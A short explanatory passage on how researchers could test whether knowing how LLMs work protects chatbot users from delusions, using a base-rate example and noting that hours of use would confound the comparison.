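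To learn whether understanding LLMs protects people from chatbot delusions, researchers would need to compare the rates among users who have that knowledge and users who don't. Suppose a tenth of all users can explain how an LLM works. If 100 of every 1,000 people with chatbot delusions could explain it too, knowledge would make no apparent difference. If only 20 could, the rate among users with that knowledge would be less than a fifth of the rate among everyone else, but reporters could still find 20 striking stories. People who understand LLMs may also spend more time using them, so a fair comparison would have to account for hours of use.
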